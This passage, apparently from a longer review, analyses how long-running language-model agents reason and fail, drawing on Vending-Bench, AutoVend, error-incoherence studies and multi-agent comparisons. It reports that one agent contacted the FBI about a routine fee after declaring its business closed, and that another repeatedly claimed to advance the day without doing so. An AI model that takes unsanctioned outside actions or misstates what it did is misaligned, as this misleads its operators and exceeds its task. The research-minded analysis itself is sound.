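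Wray and colleagues find that ReAct matches Soar's cycle except that it has no separate step for making a commitment. Soar commits when it selects an operator, and it can withdraw the operator later. It also records the reasons for some items in its memory and removes an item when its reasons no longer hold. In ReAct, a plan is just more text in the history. If an agent decides to rewrite a tax calculation because a note says that the rates changed in April, and 50 rounds later it opens a message that corrects the note, nothing in the loop connects the correction to the plan. The agent will change course only if the model makes the connection.

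A separate commitment step might therefore make agents more reliable. Wray and colleagues propose testing this but do not report having done so. They also point out that asking a model to check its own previous step is a common remedy, but the check may be as unreliable as the step.

### Breakdowns in a simple business

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods from suppliers by email and instructed a second agent to restock the machine. Each task is easy. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours, though the model had access to only the latest 30,000 tokens at any time.

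The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the worst of Sonnet's five runs ended with $476 and no sales. Most breakdowns began when the agent ordered a restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. The restock failed, and the agent only had to wait, but often it did something else. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini kept writing that it was moving on to the next day without issuing the command to do so, and it issued no working command for about 1,300 messages.

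Someone who knew only the agents' goal and information could explain how these breakdowns began. An agent that is supposed to sell goods, and has false information that they have arrived, will try to restock. The same observer would then expect the agent to check the inventory again, which took one command, and would never expect it to write to the FBI. The o3-mini run is even harder to explain without discussing how language models work. Its context had filled up with its own sentences about moving to the next day, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue a pattern. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation. Still, the agent's goal and instructions both favoured issuing the command, so the cause must lie in how the model works.

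Backlund and Petersson also considered whether sales stopped because the context had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the context filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full. They concluded that memory limits were not the cause.

The figures don't justify such a firm conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its context was full, and without it the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. That correlation doesn't show that memory was the cause either, because a model that sends more messages per day both fills its context and reaches the end of the run in fewer days. We might also expect a long delay between a full context and a breakdown if lost information were the problem, since the software starts dropping old messages only when the context is full.

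In a more direct experiment, agents running GPT-4o mini had a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, perhaps because the extra text made the relevant facts harder to pick out. This is some evidence that a larger context would not have prevented the breakdowns, although it comes from five runs per setting with one weak model.

### The same goal, different results

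By late 2026, agents were running a much larger simulated business. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse, a catalogue of 1,372 products and 40,000 yuan, and had them trade for 180 simulated days. Deliveries took three days, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The simulation based customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines.

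Each of the 15 runs, three per model, ended with more money than it started with. But only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple program that followed fixed rules for ordering, pricing and restocking. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan and the program earned 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

All the agents had the same goal, tools and starting information, so a more than threefold difference in results seems to count against Newell's claim. Different training may have given the models different knowledge, but that can't explain differences between repeated runs of one model. Kimi K3's results had a standard deviation of 42,000 yuan around an average of 92,000, although its weights and the simulated world were the same every time. Luck with customers probably explains little of this spread, because the rule-based program's result varied by only about 1% when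 Shi and colleagues changed the random demand. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 11% of its average.

The agents also failed to use information they could have obtained with one query. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. It bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158 and none had sold in that period. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to revisit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day, and added four items.

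In 13 of the 15 runs, the agents' daily growth in assets was lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. If time had helped the agents work out better strategies, growth should have been faster later in the run. Shi and colleagues caution that the weather, holidays and stock levels also changed, so the slowdown may not reflect worse decisions.

Newell's claim might not apply to these runs at all, because he was thinking of a person who has more time for a single problem. A 180-day run instead gives the agent more problems, with about the same amount of time for each. An agent can go back over its work if it spends an hour on one order, but not if it spends that hour on 60.

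### Whether longer runs produce less coherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. The researchers call variance divided by error the "incoherence" of the errors.

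Suppose an agent has to repair a program and scores 1 if the repair passes its test and 0 if it fails. If 70% of runs pass, the average score is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is 0.30, and variance makes up 70% of it, so the incoherence is 70%. If only 10% of runs pass, the incoherence is 10%. High incoherence means that another attempt might well have avoided the failure.

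Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of open models on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

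Incoherence may itself lengthen a run, since a model that has lost track of its task may write more. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4. A larger budget is closer to what Newell meant by more time than a run that happens to last longer, so this result mildly supports him.

Averaging the answers of several o4-mini runs made variance inversely proportional to the number of runs, but left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

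According to Hägele and colleagues, variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose each round pushes an agent's work off course by a random amount with a variance of 1. With no correction, the variance after 100 rounds is 100. If the agent also removes a tenth of its deviation in every round, the variance levels off at

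1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5

Newell's claim about people seems to rely on this kind of correction. A person who keeps comparing her work with her goal ends up close to the goal despite mistakes along the way, so we can predict the result from her goal. An agent that rarely makes this comparison can become unpredictable over a thousand rounds even if it is predictable over ten.

Hägele and colleagues go further and expect the failures of advanced AI systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it tracks how consistent the results are, and a system can pursue one goal steadily and still get inconsistent results, like a chess player who tries to win every game but loses in a different way each time. Their experiments also used tasks with known right answers and models from 2025, and did not establish why longer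 runs have less consistent errors.

An agent's behaviour may become more predictable from its goals in a longer run if the agent uses the extra time to check and correct its work, but not merely because the run is longer.

### Learning during a run

People also learn while they work, and Newell and his colleagues listed learning from experience among the things a human mind must be able to do. A language model's weights don't change during an episode, so the agent can keep what it finds out only as text, in its context or in notes.

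In one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to make four deliveries of four units each when the warehouse had only three units left. The software refused, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it tried the same four deliveries again and corrected the mistake the same way, although the conversation had continued from day to day and it could have recorded the lesson in a notebook that the software preserved when it compressed the context. Backlund and Petersson saw a related failure in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never read the notes again.

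The Soar architecture stores a rule whenever it resolves an impasse, so storing a lesson doesn't depend on the program deciding to take notes. Wray and colleagues call this "knowledge compilation" and say that it is not yet common in agents based on language models. They discuss several partial versions. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working procedures as short programs. Reflexion saves written reflections for its next attempt at a task, but these help little with other tasks. ExpeL draws general lessons from its experience, but only in a separate training stage.

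Generative Agents, a simulation of a village whose inhabitants are language models, comes closer to everyday memory. It stores what each inhabitant observes and, after every hundred observations or so, has the model write conclusions from them, for example that a man who spends all day in his laboratory must love research. The software later retrieves memories that are recent, important or relevant to the situation. But the inhabitants can't search their memories on purpose, as a person does when she tries to remember where she left her keys.

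Each lesson an agent stores also makes it a little harder to find the right one. Reading stored notes takes a language model little time. By the earlier formula, the example model could read 500 tokens of notes in about 35 milliseconds, while working out the lesson again in a 5,000-token chain of thought would take 105 seconds. Choosing the right note is more difficult. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested agents that choose from a library of skills and found that their choices got worse beyond a certain library size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse with one another.

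### Can a group be one rational agent?

A company could give a long job to several agents, each with its own context. Newell doubted that people in a group exchange enough information to act as one rational agent, and the same doubt might apply to these agents.

West and Shaeen contrast this with Edwin Hutchins's study of how a navy ship's crew works together. No crew member knows everything needed to sail the ship and complete its mission, but together they can sail it. An observer could predict much of what the ship does from its mission and the crew's combined knowledge. If Hutchins is right, good organisation can make up for limited communication, at least for some tasks.

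West and Shaeen think many groups are less unified than this and depend heavily on the reasoning of individual members. They also repeat Newell's warning that people easily project their own way of thinking onto groups, because they are part of the groups they try to explain. A group may seem to have a goal when no goal is driving what it does.

Groups of AI agents usually communicate in text, as people do. At 17 bits per token, a 500-token message carries at most 8,500 bits, or about one kilobyte. Unlike people, copies of the same model can also share their whole context, because one copy can read another's context and rebuild the same internal results. Reading a context of 10,000 tokens would take the example model about 0.7 seconds on an H100. The main constraint is then space, since ten agents that shared contexts of 100,000 tokens each would each need room for a million tokens.

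Most systems share much less than that. Kim and colleagues describe how agents in a group must compress what they know into messages, which loses information, while a single agent keeps everything in one history.

### When several agents beat one

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent group, the agents worked separately, and the software combined their results without comparing them. A centralised group had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised group, the agents discussed the task directly. A hybrid group had both a coordinator and direct discussion. The researchers gave each group the same total number of rounds as a single agent, so each agent in a group got fewer.

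The table gives the range of average results across the four kinds of group, as a relative change from a single agent.

| Tasks | Change from using a group |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with a centralised group. One agent searched the news and company filings in turn and made little progress on either, while a group could search them at the same time. The Minecraft tasks required steps in a fixed order, and extra agents can't shorten a chain of serial steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research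 the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a useful rule of thumb, but with only six sets of tasks, the effect of a strong single agent is hard to separate from the effect of the type of task. The Minecraft tasks, for example, had both a fixed order of steps and a fairly high single-agent score of 0.568. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out task configurations.

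Checking greatly reduced the spread of errors. By one estimate, based on the extra text that agents produced because of coordination failures, errors multiplied 17-fold in independent groups and about 4-fold in centralised ones. The effect on final results was much smaller, with groups failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The comparison might look different outside these conditions. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the agents had no user to consult in any of the six sets of tasks, and that which system wins depends on what is held equal. A company willing to pay for ten times as many tokens may prefer a group that would lose on an equal budget. But a group's advantage may not require several agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* reports that one agent with a library of skills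 can come close to a group's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay.

### The four tests for an episode and a group

| Test | One agent's episode | Independent group | Group with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, including files and tools | Only within each agent | Yes, for what the messages contain |
| Comparison | Yes, if it weighs options before acting | Only within each agent | Yes, if the coordinator weighs the proposals |
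| Continuation | Yes, but it can't undo every action | Only within each agent | Yes, through further rounds |
| Reuse | Yes, while the result is in its context or in notes that it reads | Only within each agent | Yes, if the coordinator passes the result on |

An episode can pass all four tests for deliberation in the ordinary sense. Unlike a chain of thought, it also lets the agent settle a question by trying something out instead of reasoning about it. An agent testing whether the tax file is at fault can change one rate, run the program and check the invoice total. The result may lead it to abandon a plan.

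Agents don't always pass the tests, however. Sonnet's unread notes and GLM-5.3-Flash's repeated deliveries both failed the reuse test. An agent can also run for hours without comparing anything, for instance by checking every ten minutes whether a program has finished. Actions such as sending an email also limit continuation, because the agent can later write that the email was a mistake, or send another, but can't take the first one back.

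If three agents each propose a repair and a coordinator picks one, the coordinator compares the options in its own chain of thought. The other agents supply information, much as tools do, so the group passes the comparison test because the coordinator does. Hutchins's ship is a more interesting case because no crew member has all the relevant knowledge. To test whether a group of agents works this way, researchers could give each agent a different fact, change one fact, and see whether the group's choice changes even though no agent ever had all the facts in its context.
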